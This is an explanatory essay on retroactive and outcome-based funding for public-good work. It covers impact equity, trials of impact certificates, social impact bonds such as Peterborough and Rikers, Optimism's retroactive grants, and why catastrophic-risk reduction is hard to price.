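Founders could avoid most of these difficulties by starting a company. Its shares are legal property, staff can hold them and sell them for income, and courts have long experience with disputes over them. Chen suggests that small philanthropic funds buy shares in new companies that work on AI safety, and that large funders later reward the successful ones. A large funder could pay the company a prize, or invest at a higher price and offer to buy out some earlier shareholders.

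Suppose a fund pays $100,000 for 10 per cent of a company that builds a safety tool and gives it away. If a large philanthropy judges the tool worth $5 million and pays the company that much, the fund's stake gives it a claim to $500,000 before tax. The founders and engineers also share in the gain, without the limits that apply to charities. Chen compares the philanthropy's role to that of the buyers behind Frontier.

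Carol N and Austin think AI safety groups should consider this route more often. Some could, for instance, sell tests of AI systems, monitoring tools or training. Customers respond faster than grantmakers, who may take months to decide, and a company with growing revenue can expand without a donor's permission. Apollo Research and Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, both began as nonprofits and later created companies to grow.

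The main financial cost is the loss of tax-deductible donations. A donor who pays tax at 37 per cent can give a charity $1 for every 63 cents of after-tax income, which makes the donation 59 per cent larger. Carol N and Austin reply that an extra 10 per cent chance of becoming ten times as big is worth far more. In their example, that chance raises the organisation's expected size by 90 per cent, which is more than 59 per cent but not overwhelmingly more. The advantage disappears if the extra chance is below about 6.5 per cent. The advantage is also in size, and a company can become large by doing something its founders did not intend.

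A public benefit corporation is meant to reduce that danger. Its charter names a public benefit, and its directors must balance it against shareholders' interests. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the form. But Carol N and Austin concede that the law does little to make such companies put the public first. They think the form offers some protection against investors, and they advise founders to choose investors who share their aims.

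Stewart doubts that many organisations can pursue profit and public benefit equally well, because the greatest successes in either usually require near-obsession and the choices that lead to very high profits are seldom the ones that do most good. He thinks a company that does a lot of good but earns little could probably have been a nonprofit. He also expects a large increase in philanthropic money would make grants quicker and let nonprofits grow faster. Chen is less hopeful. He says two of Manifund's own projects have waited weeks or months while each funder asked why another was not paying, which is the "funder chicken" that impact equity was supposed to end.

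Chen and Stewart also disagree about whether ordinary shares reward the right people. Chen cites the fortunes of Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as evidence that companies give credit to those who deserve it. Stewart replies that high executive pay has many causes, including a chief executive's influence over the board, and that some senior engineers may have contributed more than their bosses for far less money.

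Much AI safety work, however, has no customers to charge. Carol N and Austin list published research, public advocacy and work for those who cannot pay, such as animals, as clearer fits for nonprofits. They add that an organisation that watches over AI companies should probably not take their money. Timaeus's research would be hard to sell, as would the journalism supported by Tarbell, another charity on the demonstration site. A company could do such work if a philanthropy promised to reward it afterwards, but its investors would need to trust that promise as much as holders of impact equity would.

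## Trials of impact certificates with real money

Since 2015, several groups have spent real money on impact certificates for single pieces of work, though donors have not yet traded shares in a whole charity. The sums were small. The first trial had a budget of $10,000, and the best documented one paid out about $31,000.

### The Impact Purchase

In 2015 Paul Christiano tested his idea with fellow researcher Katja Grace. In *$10k of Experimental EA Funding*, they invited applications for a first round in March and promised to reconsider unsold work in later rounds. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good.

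Sellers in the auction stated the lowest price they would accept for part of the credit for something they had done. Kuhn, one of the sellers, writes in *Explaining impact purchases* that the price he named determined whether he sold but not how much he received, so he had no reason to exaggerate it.

*Impact purchase first round results* (The Impact Purchase, 2015) reports two purchases from eight submissions. The buyers paid Kuhn $600 for half of a blog post reviewing the evidence on donation matching, and Oliver Habryka $400 for 3 per cent of his work organising parties for readers of a popular online novel. At those prices, the whole post would be worth $1,200 and all of Habryka's work about $13,300.

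To compare such different things, Christiano and Grace estimated how much each would add to donations within effective altruism. They thought a full understanding of donation matching would raise an extra $6,000 a year, that Kuhn's post supplied a thirtieth of it, and that the benefit would last three years:

$6,000 × 3 ÷ 30 = $600.

The buyers valued Habryka's contribution to the parties at $4,875, a quarter of the total from counting $15 for each of 1,300 guests. They used these estimates only to rank the projects, and paid at least twice the estimated amounts. They did not try to value three other submissions. In two of these, it was hard to separate the seller's contribution from other people's.

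According to *Impact purchase round 2*, the buyers then paid $1,000 for one seventieth of the founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne. They credited the city's whole community with about $100,000 of good a year for at least five years, attributed a tenth of that to the formal group, and settled on a total of $70,000. In the next round, about a month later, they paid $1,700 for another seventieth, which implied a total price of $119,000, although their estimate had not changed.

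The third round also brought in outside buyers. *Impact purchase round 3* records that a buyer called Larks bought Christiano and Grace's 3 per cent of Habryka's work for $300, a quarter less than they had paid. Owen Cotton-Barratt bought a third of Kuhn's post from them for $400, the price they had paid. The two outsiders spent another $900 on new certificates. This was real trading, though Christiano and Grace had designed the scheme so that they couldn't expect to profit from it.

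Valuing the work took a lot of effort for such small purchases. One applicant offered a 90-minute computer science lesson for 25 young children. Christiano and Grace imagined repeating it two million times and compared the result with the American research budget. They concluded that the lesson was worth about $5, but called the exercise ridiculous.

By the end of the year, the organizers had spent only half the money. *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) explains that few new people were applying each month, and that the auction rules meant to discourage dishonest prices had made the process much more burdensome for everyone. For the last $5,000, sellers could send a sentence about their work and an asking price. The scheme lapsed after that round.

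Kuhn had warned that the scheme's incentives would disappear if Christiano and Grace stopped buying and nobody replaced them. The first sellers had done their work before they could have known about the scheme, so the purchases could not have caused that work. The purchases could only encourage future work, and only if people expected more purchases to follow.

Some people did want to be paid this way. In *The Case for Impact Purchase*, a later essay, an organiser of AI safety events complains that grants take months to arrive, while the organiser often starts a project before having a proper plan. After discussing the idea with readers, the organiser became less enthusiastic about it. People who lived by selling their impact would have an uncertain income, which might push them towards short-term work. The organiser now preferred to pay people with good track records a salary and let them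 choose their own projects.

### A platform without retroactive funders

In the summer of 2022 a start-up called Impact Markets offered to buy shares in articles on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Impact Markets' *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* reports that only 3 of the 20 valid submissions were new, and that the organisers were fairly sure they had influenced the creation of those three. The other 17 articles already existed, so any money for them rewarded past work.

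The start-up then focused on AI safety, first as AI Safety Impact Markets and later as GiveWiki. Its founder says it could not find retroactive funders after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022. FTX's founder had been one of the largest donors in effective altruism, and his philanthropic fund closed with the company.

Without those funders, the platform could reward early donors only with influence. Donors registered their past gifts, and those who had backed successful projects got more say in which charities the platform recommended. In 2023, people who together gave about $390,000 a year had registered interest in using the recommendations but had not promised to follow them.

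### The forecasting mini-grants of 2023

Scott Alexander ran the next trial with Manifold Markets, the play-money prediction site from which Manifund grew. In March 2023 they promised to spend between $20,000 and $40,000 on certificates for successful projects related to forecasting. Alexander had argued in *Impact Markets* that a project's certificate should be sold in fractions, and that nobody should pay until investors had pledged enough to fund the whole project.

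Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and the organisers offered to buy every certificate at the median valuation. Alexander published the results on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. At the judges' medians, investors lost money on 17 of the 18 projects. Alexander and Austin Chen then decided to pay $10,000 more for two projects they especially liked, which brought the number of profitable investments to three.

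The table shows four of the projects, along with one that attracted no investors. Each valuation is for the whole project.

| Project | Valuation when sold | Final valuation | Return to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality course at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 | 25-fold |
| OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for students | About $5,000 | $9,200 | 1.8-fold |
| Manifolio, a tool for sizing bets | About $5,300 | $9,200 | 1.7-fold |
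| Study of long-term forecasts | $3,000 | $2,000 | Loss of a third |
| Base Rate Times, a news site built on prediction markets | $20,000 asked, none sold | $6,000 | None |

One of OPTIC's three founders, Saul, kept 22 per cent of its certificate, and three investors bought the rest. The largest investor, Domenic Denicola, paid $3,306 for 66 per cent, which valued the whole certificate at about $5,000. The founders used the money to run a pilot tournament with 31 competitors. At the final value of $9,200, the trial's organisers owed Denicola $6,072, Saul $2,024 and the other two investors $1,104 between them. Denicola made 84 per cent on his investment, but only because OPTIC was one of the two projects for which the organisers raised their offer, and he would have lost money at the judges' median valuation.

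Investors' prices were a poor guide to the judges' valuations. The project that raised the most, $8,000, subsidised real-money prediction markets on the site Polymarket. It went as planned, but the judges struggled to see why it was better than the many markets already on the site. It was among the 13 projects outside the judges' top five, which were worth $2,225 in total, so its investors must have lost most of their money. The rationality course, which produced the best return, had sold for $300. Its founder had expected about 10 students and got 60.

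The founder of the course gained little from the high final valuation because he had sold the entire certificate. His investor collected the whole $7,500, and Alexander invited the founder to apply separately for some of his other expenses. Marcel, who ran the Base Rate Times, made the opposite mistake by valuing his project at $20,000. He found no investors and built it with his own money. Alexander thought an ordinary grant would have served Marcel better. It could have covered his costs without anyone having to agree on the finished site's value.

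Investors as a group had little chance of making a profit, because the prices they paid valued the 18 projects at about $45,000 in total, and Alexander had said he might spend at most $40,000. The final payout of $31,125 was only slightly less than the $33,220 they invested, but part of it went to founders who had kept shares, so comparing the two figures overstates investors' returns. Measured against the $45,000 valuation, the shares returned about 69 cents per dollar on average.

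The judges also had trouble agreeing. Devansh Mehta was building an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Four judges recommended fairly low sums, but the fifth, Marcus Abramovitch, recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others had assigned to all 18 projects together. The median recommendation was $1,000. Mehta had not finished the project, so the judges had to guess whether it would succeed, as they would have for a grant application. Alexander let Mehta and his main investor choose between taking the $1,000 and waiting for the outcome, in which case he would pay up to $10,000 if the project succeeded and nothing if it failed.

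Finished projects could also be hard to value. In one rough calculation, Alexander valued the Maryland course at $100,000 by estimating how many students would go on to donate or work for good causes. He then lowered the figure because he doubted such estimates and because the course had little to do with forecasting. Most judges valued it at between $5,000 and $10,000. An investor therefore had to predict both how many students would attend and how sceptical the judges would be about the students' future careers.

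Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. It had funded some good projects, nobody had found a way to cheat, and as far as he knew nobody felt cheated. But investors were meant to pick projects that the final funders would value, and he and Chen disagreed with many of their choices. He also thought the trial barely resembled a real market, since it had one buyer, a fixed sale date and a small, capped budget. Chen was an investor, a judge and a funder of the same project, Manifolio, an overlap that Alexander allowed in a test run.

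### Selling part of a possible prize

The next certificates already had a payer in place. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran an essay contest on AI risk with $225,000 in prizes. Manifund let contestants sell shares of whatever they might win. In its example, Alice sells Bob a fifth of her possible winnings for $1,000, then wins the $25,000 third prize and pays him $5,000.

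Manifund offered $50 for 5 per cent of every essay written in good faith, which values an essay at $1,000. It calculated expected winnings of $5,625 for an author with a 5 per cent chance at each of the top three prizes. Such an author would give up about $281 in expected winnings for a certain $50. Manifund recommended selling 10 to 20 per cent at a valuation close to the expected winnings, which would give the author some money even if the essay won nothing.

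This arrangement avoided the hardest problem with impact certificates. Open Philanthropy would pay the winners whether or not anyone bought shares, so investors only had to predict the judges' decisions. Open Philanthropy agreed to let authors sell shares but had no formal role in the scheme. The contest could therefore test whether authors wanted to pass some of their risk to investors, but not whether a philanthropist would pay investors for finished work.

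### The market attached to ACX Grants 2024

After the mini-grants, Alexander wanted established funders to consider buying certificates on the same terms as making grants. He arranged this for his own grant programme, ACX Grants 2024. Once he had chosen which applicants to fund directly, the rest could seek investors on Manifund.

In an early update, Astral Codex Ten reports that 317 proposals remained and that about 140 applicants were interested and qualified. Only 44 had answered Manifund's emails, signed the documents and put their projects on the market. The number later passed 50, according to Manifund. The projects covered subjects including biotechnology, AI alignment and the law on chickens.

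Manifund named five possible retroactive funders: the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the next round of ACX Grants, and two funds that support animal welfare and effective altruism infrastructure. Together they gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year, far more than the organisers of the mini-grants had to spend. They had expressed an interest in buying certificates but had not set money aside. Investors could use their winnings only for further donations.

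The funders were supposed to divide the grant they would have made beforehand by the project's chance of success. If G is the grant and p the chance of success, a successful project earns

G ÷ p.

Suppose a fund would give $20,000 to a conference with a 50 per cent chance of going well. If investors pay for it instead and it succeeds, the fund pays them $40,000. If five of ten such conferences succeed, the fund pays $200,000, the same as for ten grants. Investors who financed all ten would also have spent $200,000, so they would only break even after a year. To profit, they would have to choose conferences more likely to succeed than the fund believed. If eight of their ten succeeded, they would receive $320,000.

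That is a sensible way to reward good judgement, but the rule is unclear for projects that the funder would have rejected. A commenter under Manifund's announcement gave the example of a $10 project that a funder thinks has a 1 per cent chance of producing $100 of value. Its expected value is $1, so the funder would turn it down. An investor who knows better pays for it, and it succeeds. If G is the grant the funder would have made, the investor gets nothing. If G is the project's expected value, the investor gets $100. The commenter was told that each funder would decide.

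This matters because the market was most useful for projects that funders had underrated. Alexander had already turned down every project on it, so investors were betting that he or another funder would later admit to having underrated a project and pay for it. The commenter thought some investors would end up feeling misled.

The same commenter worried that funders would pay too much. A funder might get $10 worth of good by giving Alice a $1 grant, but have to pay $10 for the same result afterwards. Others replied that funders could make the cheap grants first. A funder that followed the G ÷ p rule would also pay no more on average than it did for grants, as in the conference example.

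Manifund expected the funders to award money about a year after the launch. Its 2026 retrospective does not mention the 2024 market or any payments from it. Manifund still supports impact markets and would probably have mentioned a success, so investors may have received little or nothing.

### Repaying early grantmakers in budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the five funders on Manifund's list, already had a simpler system. It gives selected grantmakers a budget for quick "speculation grants". If the fund later decides to support the same project, it repays the early grantmaker by adding to that person's budget. Lightcone Commons, a newer fund, includes a successor to this system.

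Suppose two grantmakers start with $100,000 each and spend all of it on early grants. The fund later supports every project chosen by the first and none chosen by the second. The first then has $100,000 to grant again and the second has nothing. Over time, more of the money goes to grantmakers whose choices the fund supports.

This works, while the certificate markets struggled, because the funder has its own reason to repay. The Survival and Flourishing Fund wants good grantmakers to keep finding projects, and can help them at little cost by refilling their budgets. The early grantmakers risk no money of their own, so they don't need a profit to make up for losses.

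However, speculation grants test a much weaker idea than impact certificates do. An early grantmaker succeeds by predicting what the fund will support, and the fund may decide long before anyone can tell what the project achieved.

### Manifund's verdict

In Manifund's 2026 retrospective, Chen explains why its small trials did not prove the idea. He writes that small markets are not worth the complication because few people have the judgement of an early-stage investor and coordinating everyone takes too much work. Manifund's history supports this. Chen and Rachel Weinberg built the site for the mini-grants in less than two weeks, then had nothing to do for six months while the projects ran. During the wait they found a donor willing to fund regranting, and Manifund has since spent most of its time on regranting and other grant programmes.

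Some of the overhead comes from the small sums involved. Five judges valuing 18 projects had to make 90 valuations to distribute about $31,000, or one for roughly every $350. If a careful valuation takes three hours and an hour is worth $50, the judges' time costs $13,500, or 43 per cent of the payout. With a hundred times the money and ten times as long for each valuation, the figure would be about 4 per cent. Larger sums would also give investors more reason to study projects before buying, since a $300 course doesn't justify a week of research.

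More money would not have settled the disagreement over Mehta's project or helped the judges decide when it was ready to assess. The trials' small size does not explain the shortage of buyers either. The funders named for the 2024 market had millions of dollars to spend each year but had not committed any of it. Christiano and Grace did commit money, and outsiders bought some of their certificates, but nobody took over when they stopped. A larger market would need a larger commitment from someone, and these small trials gave funders little reason to make one.

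Chen hopes that AI models will make unusual projects cheaper to value. That could make small markets more practical, but investors would still need someone willing to pay them at the end.

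## Social impact bonds and Optimism's retroactive grants

The charity certificate trials struggled to find funders who would commit to buying results, but a social impact bond starts with that commitment. A government contracts to pay for a measured improvement, such as fewer crimes, and private investors then pay upfront for a service that might produce it. The investors can lose everything, so it is not a bond in the ordinary sense.

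### How the money moves

An intermediary usually raises the money, hires charities to run the service and manages their work. An independent assessor then measures the result, and the government pays the investors according to a formula in the contract. The charities get their fees whatever the result, so small groups that could not wait years for payment can take part.

In an invented example, 1,000 people leave prison in a year and would normally receive 1,500 new convictions between them. Investors put £2 million into a service to help these people. The government will pay £15,000 for each new conviction avoided, up to £3 million in total, but only if new convictions fall by at least 10 per cent.

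| Fall in reconvictions | Number avoided | Government pays | Investors' gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | Nothing | −£2 million |
| 9% | 135 | Nothing | −£2 million |
| 10% | 150 | £2.25 million | +£0.25 million |
| 15% | 225 | £3 million | +£1 million |

If each reconviction costs the government £20,000, a 10 per cent fall saves it £3 million, of which it keeps £750,000 after paying investors. A 9 per cent fall saves it £2.7 million, and it pays investors nothing. The threshold protects the government from paying for a fall that happened by chance, but it also means a small measurement error can determine whether investors get their money back.

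### Peterborough prison

The first social impact bond began in 2010 at Peterborough prison in England. It paid for help with housing, benefits and other practical problems for men released after sentences of less than a year, who at the time received no statutory supervision. Social Finance, a non-profit intermediary, raised £5 million from 17 investors. The Ministry of Justice and the Big Lottery Fund promised to repay them if reconvictions fell far enough.

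*Lessons learned from the planning and early implementation of the Social Impact Bond* (Disley, Rubin and colleagues, 2011) describes the bond's terms. The bond was to cover three cohorts of about 1,000 men each. A 10 per cent fall in reconvictions in any cohort would trigger a payment for that cohort. If no cohort reached 10 per cent, a 7.5 per cent fall across all three would trigger a payment. The payment was a fixed sum for each reconviction avoided, up to a limit. Neither side disclosed the sum, but some ministry officials thought it generous. Social Finance expected a 10 per cent fall to earn investors about 7.5 per cent a year.

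The contract counted every eligible man who left the prison, including those who refused help. Otherwise the charities could have improved their results by working only with the men least likely to reoffend. The contract also counted the number of reconvictions per man, so the charities still had a reason to help a man after his first reconviction.

The assessors estimated what would have happened without the service by matching each Peterborough man with ten similar men released from other prisons. Jolliffe and Hedderman (2014) report in *Peterborough Social Impact Bond* that the 936 men in the first cohort averaged 1.42 reconvictions in the following year, compared with 1.55 for the matched men. This 8.4 per cent reduction was about two dozen reconvictions short of the level needed for an early payment.

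The second cohort also narrowly missed an early payment, with a 9.7 per cent fall in reoffending. The combined fall, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough*, was 9.0 per cent, which was enough to trigger the final payment. In 2017 the investors got their money back with a return of just over 3 per cent a year, according to *Peterborough Social Impact Bond shown to cut reoffending and make investor returns* (2017) by Barrow Cadbury Trust, one of the investors.

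The bond had no third cohort because the government introduced supervision for short-sentence prisoners across the country, which duplicated the service and made its effect impractical to measure. The ministry paid for another year of the service directly. A social impact bond's contract fixes the payment, but a later change in government policy can still remove the investor's chance to earn it.

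### How solid was the 9 per cent?

The matched men may not have been a fair comparison. When the assessors tested their method on men released in 2008, two years before the service began, the Peterborough men already had 4 per cent fewer reconvictions than the matched men (1.64 each, compared with 1.71). Jolliffe and Hedderman say this difference could have been due to chance. If it was real and persisted, nearly half of the measured fall was not due to the service.

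A second team tried to reproduce the first cohort's 8.4 per cent fall and got 2.6 per cent. *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond* (Dorsett, 2017) explains that the difference is not statistically significant, because both estimates are so imprecise. Dorsett himself estimated a fall of about 7 per cent for that cohort, but the data were consistent with anything from a 17 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. For the second cohort, changing the rule for which prisoners to count moved his estimate from 6.7 to 12.7 per cent. He used a slightly different set of prisons from the official evaluation, so his figures don't replace the official ones.

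If the ministry had used the 2.6 per cent estimate for the first cohort and kept 9.7 per cent for the second, the average would have been about 6.2 per cent, and the investors would have received nothing. A reviewer recommended keeping the published result, and the ministry agreed.

The ministry considered a randomised trial, which would have given a more reliable comparison, but nobody wanted to turn away men who asked for help. Even the simpler method took a lot of work. The prison had given Social Finance incorrect data, so its charities had worked with 42 men who did not qualify and missed 41 who did. The assessors waited 11 months for an agreed list and usable data.

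### What the investors added

The bond funded a new service before there were any results, so in that sense the promise of later payment worked. It is harder to show that an ordinary grant would have worked less well.

*The payment by results Social Impact Bond pilot at HMP Peterborough* (Disley, Giacomantonio and colleagues, 2015) found that staff could get money quickly for things such as a night's accommodation, and that managers replaced or added charities as they learned what the men needed. The service also had a full-time director and a shared database. Other programmes had similar features without a bond, and the evaluators concluded that these innovations were not necessarily due to how the service was funded.

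The bond probably brought in some new money. Most of the investors were charities and foundations, which might have paid for the service anyway, but many used their endowments, which they would normally invest for profit, rather than their grant budgets. Some had never funded work on crime before. Several investors cared as much about testing the idea as about the return. NextBillion's *World's first social impact bond achieved goals and repaid investors* (2017) reports experts' view that investors could have earned 3 per cent with less risk.

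Not every investor examined the project closely either, although such scrutiny is supposed to be a benefit of using investors. One of the smaller investors told the 2011 evaluators that it had relied on the judgement of a larger foundation, Esmée Fairbairn: "if it's good enough for Esmeé Fairbairn, it's good enough for us".

### Rikers Island

The first American social impact bond, in 2012, financed a decision-making course for 16- to 18-year-olds held in New York City's Rikers Island jail. Nearly half of these teenagers returned within a year. *Social Impact Bond Project at Rikers Island*, by MDRC, the non-profit that managed the project, describes the original plan. Goldman Sachs would lend $9.6 million over four years, and Bloomberg Philanthropies, the then mayor's foundation, would guarantee $7.2 million of it.

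If the course reduced the days teenagers spent back in jail by 10 per cent, the city would repay the $9.6 million. It would pay more for a larger reduction, up to $11.7 million for 20 per cent. The database of Oxford's Government Outcomes Lab (GO Lab) also lists a minimum payment for a reduction of 8.5 per cent.

Under this plan Goldman risked $2.4 million to gain at most $2.1 million. Ignoring interest and assuming every success earned the maximum, it needed at least a 53 per cent chance of success to break even. Without the guarantee it would have needed at least 82 per cent.

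Parsons, Weiss and Wei (2016) found in *Impact Evaluation of the Adolescent Behavioral Learning Experience (ABLE) Program* that the course made no difference. They had wanted to run a randomised trial, but in the pilot the jail moved about 40 per cent of the teenagers out of the housing units to which the researchers had assigned them. So they compared teenagers admitted in 2013 with similar ones admitted between 2006 and 2010.

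A lot could have changed in the city between those years, including policing and crime. To allow for this, the evaluators also followed 19-year-olds, who were too old for the course. In simplified form,

effect of the course = change among 16- to 18-year-olds − change among 19-year-olds.

If days back in jail had fallen by 12 per cent among the younger group and 10 per cent among the older one, the evaluators would have credited the course with only the difference of 2 percentage points. In fact, the two groups followed similar trends. Most of the teenagers who stayed at least a week had attended a session, so a lack of contact with the course does not explain its failure. However, fewer than half of the participants reached one of its main milestones.

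The city paid nothing, and the project ended after three years. By then Goldman had lent $7.2 million, of which Bloomberg Philanthropies covered $6 million, according to City Limits. Goldman therefore lost about $1.2 million. A city official told The Bond Buyer's *No Success Like Failure* that the bond had let the city test an idea without risk to taxpayers. This is true of the outcome payment, but the foundation bore most of the loss. If it had paid for the course directly, it would have spent $1.2 million more and learned the same thing.

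Goldman's involvement did not ensure a good choice of programme either. Parsons and colleagues note that earlier studies of the same therapy had found a small benefit on average, but a randomised study of young offenders had found none. Because most of its loan was guaranteed, Goldman had less reason to worry about that study than an investor with the whole sum at risk.

### The Utah preschool bond and its baseline

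Every social impact bond pays for the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. If B is the number of bad outcomes expected without the service, A is the number that occurred, and v is the value the contract puts on avoiding one, the payment is

v × (B − A).

Anyone can count A. B, the baseline, is an estimate, and both the investors and the charity benefit from a high one.

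In Utah, Goldman Sachs and the businessman J. B. Pritzker financed preschool places for children from poor families. The contract paid investors for each child who was expected to need special education but did not. The programme predicted which children would need it by giving them a picture vocabulary test in English before they started preschool. In the first group, 110 four-year-olds had very low scores, and only one of them used special education in kindergarten. In 2015 Goldman received a first payment of more than $260,000, or about $2,400 for each of the other 109.

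Early-education researchers who reviewed the results for the New York Times doubted the baseline. There was no comparison group, so the contract assumed that all 110 children would have needed special education without preschool. Some of them probably scored badly because they spoke another language at home. The researchers noted that even well-funded preschools had reduced the use of special education by half at most, while Utah's bond implied a reduction of 99 per cent.

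If only 30 of the 110 children would have needed special education without preschool, then preschool prevented 29 cases, not 109, and the payment at the same rate should have been about $70,000. Preschool may still have done the children a lot of good, but the contract provided no way to distinguish a good programme from one that had enrolled children who were never likely to need special education.

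Overstating the baseline, like overcounting in carbon removal, is hard to prevent because both sides may welcome a favourable number. The government gets a success to announce and the investors get paid. The Rikers evaluation was better protected because it had a comparison group of 19-year-olds, whose results could reveal a change unrelated to the course. In Utah, a similar group of children without preschool places could have done the same.

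### Many small contracts

Governments and investors tried these bonds widely but on a small scale. According to Price and Bank, 89 bonds had raised $322 million in 19 countries by the time of Peterborough's final results in 2017. They averaged about $3.6 million each, and the total is far less than the donors promised in the pneumococcal AMC. A year earlier, *Social Impact Bonds* (Liner, 2016) counted nine in the United States, with $91.6 million of private money.

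The cost of setting up a bond matters more when the contract is small. Social Finance spent about two and a half person-years developing the Peterborough bond, or about one for every £2 million raised. It also received more than 300 hours of free legal advice, and the ministry, the Treasury and the investors did their own work. The scheme needed six kinds of contract. Later bonds could reuse some of the legal structure, but a bond for preschool needs a different outcome measure, baseline and price from one for prisons.

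Investors at Peterborough were also expected to wait three to four years for the first possible payment, according to Disley and colleagues' 2011 report, mostly because it would take time to assemble a cohort and follow it for a year. Social Finance thought this was about as long as investors would accept if they could not sell their stakes. *A successful Social Impact Bond* (2017), a post by an advocate of a tradable alternative, treats the lack of trading as a weakness of the model.

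Still, outside investors, including foundations and a bank, did provide money upfront. GO Lab records that one New York State bond was open to wealthy clients of Merrill Lynch and U.S. Trust. Like an AMC, and unlike impact equity, the bonds gave investors a buyer with a legal duty to pay, but somebody had to define success in advance.

### A software network as the final buyer

Unlike social impact bonds, Optimism's retroactive grants don't define the outcome in advance. Optimism is a network built on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger), and it processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum does. Like most such networks, it depends on free software that few people help fund.

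In July 2021 Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, and the Optimism team proposed that Optimism reward public-interest projects after they had proved useful. They argued that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful. A group of voters would judge finished projects and pay the best ones. They hoped this would give founders of these projects the chance of a payout like the one from selling a successful start-up. A project could issue tokens to early backers, who would gain if the voters later rewarded it.

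A network like Optimism has two advantages over a charity as the final buyer. It can benefit from what it buys, because better free tools attract developers and users, whose transactions bring in fees. It also has a treasury of its own tokens, called OP. Optimism set aside a fifth of the initial supply for retroactive grants, so it did not have to find donors before each round. But recipients who sell their tokens may push down the price for other holders, and a grant promised in OP is worth less in dollars if the price falls.

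The first four rounds paid the following sums.

| Round | Total | Projects paid | How voters decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, late 2021 | $1 million | 58 | Quadratic voting |
| 2, early 2023 | 10 million OP | 195 | Each voter divided up the budget |
| 3, winter 2023–24 | 30 million OP | 501 | Median of the amounts voters proposed |
| 4, mid-2024 | 10 million OP | 207 | Voters set weights for measures of use |

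Under quadratic voting, giving a project n votes takes n² credits. Ten votes take a hundred credits, so a voter can show strong support for a project but uses many credits to do so. In the third round, a project received roughly the median of the amounts that voters proposed for it, provided enough of them had voted on it. If five voters propose 0, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 500,000 OP, the median is 20,000, so the voter who proposed 500,000 cannot decide the result alone.

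Under either rule, voters lacked the time to study the projects, which gave well-known projects an advantage. More than 600 projects applied in the third round, and a voter who spent ten minutes on each would have needed over 100 hours.

In the fourth round, voters therefore judged measures instead of projects. Suppose they give 60 per cent of the weight to transactions and 40 per cent to users. A project with 2 per cent of all transactions and 1 per cent of users then earns 1.6 per cent of the budget, or 160,000 of the 10 million OP. This method is quicker and more consistent, but it rewards only what can be measured on the network, and developers can generate extra transactions that nobody needs. In 2025 Optimism went further and used formulas to calculate rewards every month. Developers could then predict their rewards much better, but the scheme had become more like a subsidy for use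 than a judgement of finished work.

Optimism's early payments mostly rewarded software that developers had already written, so they cannot have caused it. Later rounds could have encouraged new work, because developers had seen the network pay several times. The size of this effect is unclear, because successful projects often had other funding or incentives, including other grants, investors and their own plans to make money, and the retroactive grants had no comparison group like the one at Peterborough.

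The 2021 proposal included backers who would buy shares of projects' rewards in advance, but they did not become a regular part of the system. Two years later, the network was still paying projects without such investors. Optimism had a large fund and kept spending it, which solved the problem that stopped most charity markets. But a backer would have had to predict the voters' choices, the rules of the next round and the price of OP, while a developer could apply for the reward without giving any of it away.

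## What catastrophic risk changes

Funders can observe much less of what a project achieves when it helps to prevent a catastrophe. Optimism's voters, by contrast, could see how many people used a piece of software, and UNICEF could count vaccine doses. Projects in this field can also do enormous harm, there may be nobody alive to collect a reward, and a danger may arrive before a commitment has had time to work.

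### Nobody sees the catastrophe that didn't happen

Suppose a project is meant to cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A funder thinks it equally likely that the project works as intended and that it does nothing. A year then passes safely. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives

P(works | safe year) = (0.99 × 0.5) ÷ (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.5025.

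The safe year has raised the funder's confidence by a quarter of a percentage point. Ten safe years would raise it to about 52.5 per cent. To become 90 per cent confident, the funder would need about 216 safe years in a row, and even if the project works, there is only an 11 per cent chance of a run that long.

Even with a comparison group, the Peterborough assessors could not measure the effect of the service precisely. An effect on the risk of a global catastrophe would be harder to measure, because there is only one world and so no comparison group.

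A funder can instead pay for an intermediate output, such as the stockpiled doses that Project BioShield paid for. The supplier then knows what it has to deliver, but the funder has to judge how much the output reduces the risk. This works well for a vaccine, which will probably help if the disease spreads, but badly for lobbying to prevent future pandemics, one of the hard cases that Scott Alexander considers in *Impact Markets*. He also expects founders to do the minimum that a published price list rewards. For example, a charity paid for each person it teaches would teach each of them as little as it could.

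Forecasters can estimate the reduction in risk directly. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent a year, or 0.4 per cent with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. That reduction of 0.85 percentage points would avoid at least 850 expected deaths a year. A funder willing to pay $10,000 for each expected death avoided could therefore offer $8.5 million a year for the two measures.

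The price depends heavily on whom the funder asks. Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) about a secure communication network linking all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25 per cent, and the median superforecaster said 15 per cent. The two groups disagreed more about the risk itself. The median expert saw a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster saw a 1 per cent chance. Multiplying these medians gives a rough risk reduction of 1.25 percentage points for the experts and 0.15 points for the superforecasters. At $10,000 per expected death averted, the network is worth $1.25 billion on the experts' figures and $150 million on the superforecasters'.

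Better forecasting methods may not close such gaps. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) also found extraordinary uncertainty in numerical estimates and attributed it mainly to deep disagreement about how nuclear crises escalate.

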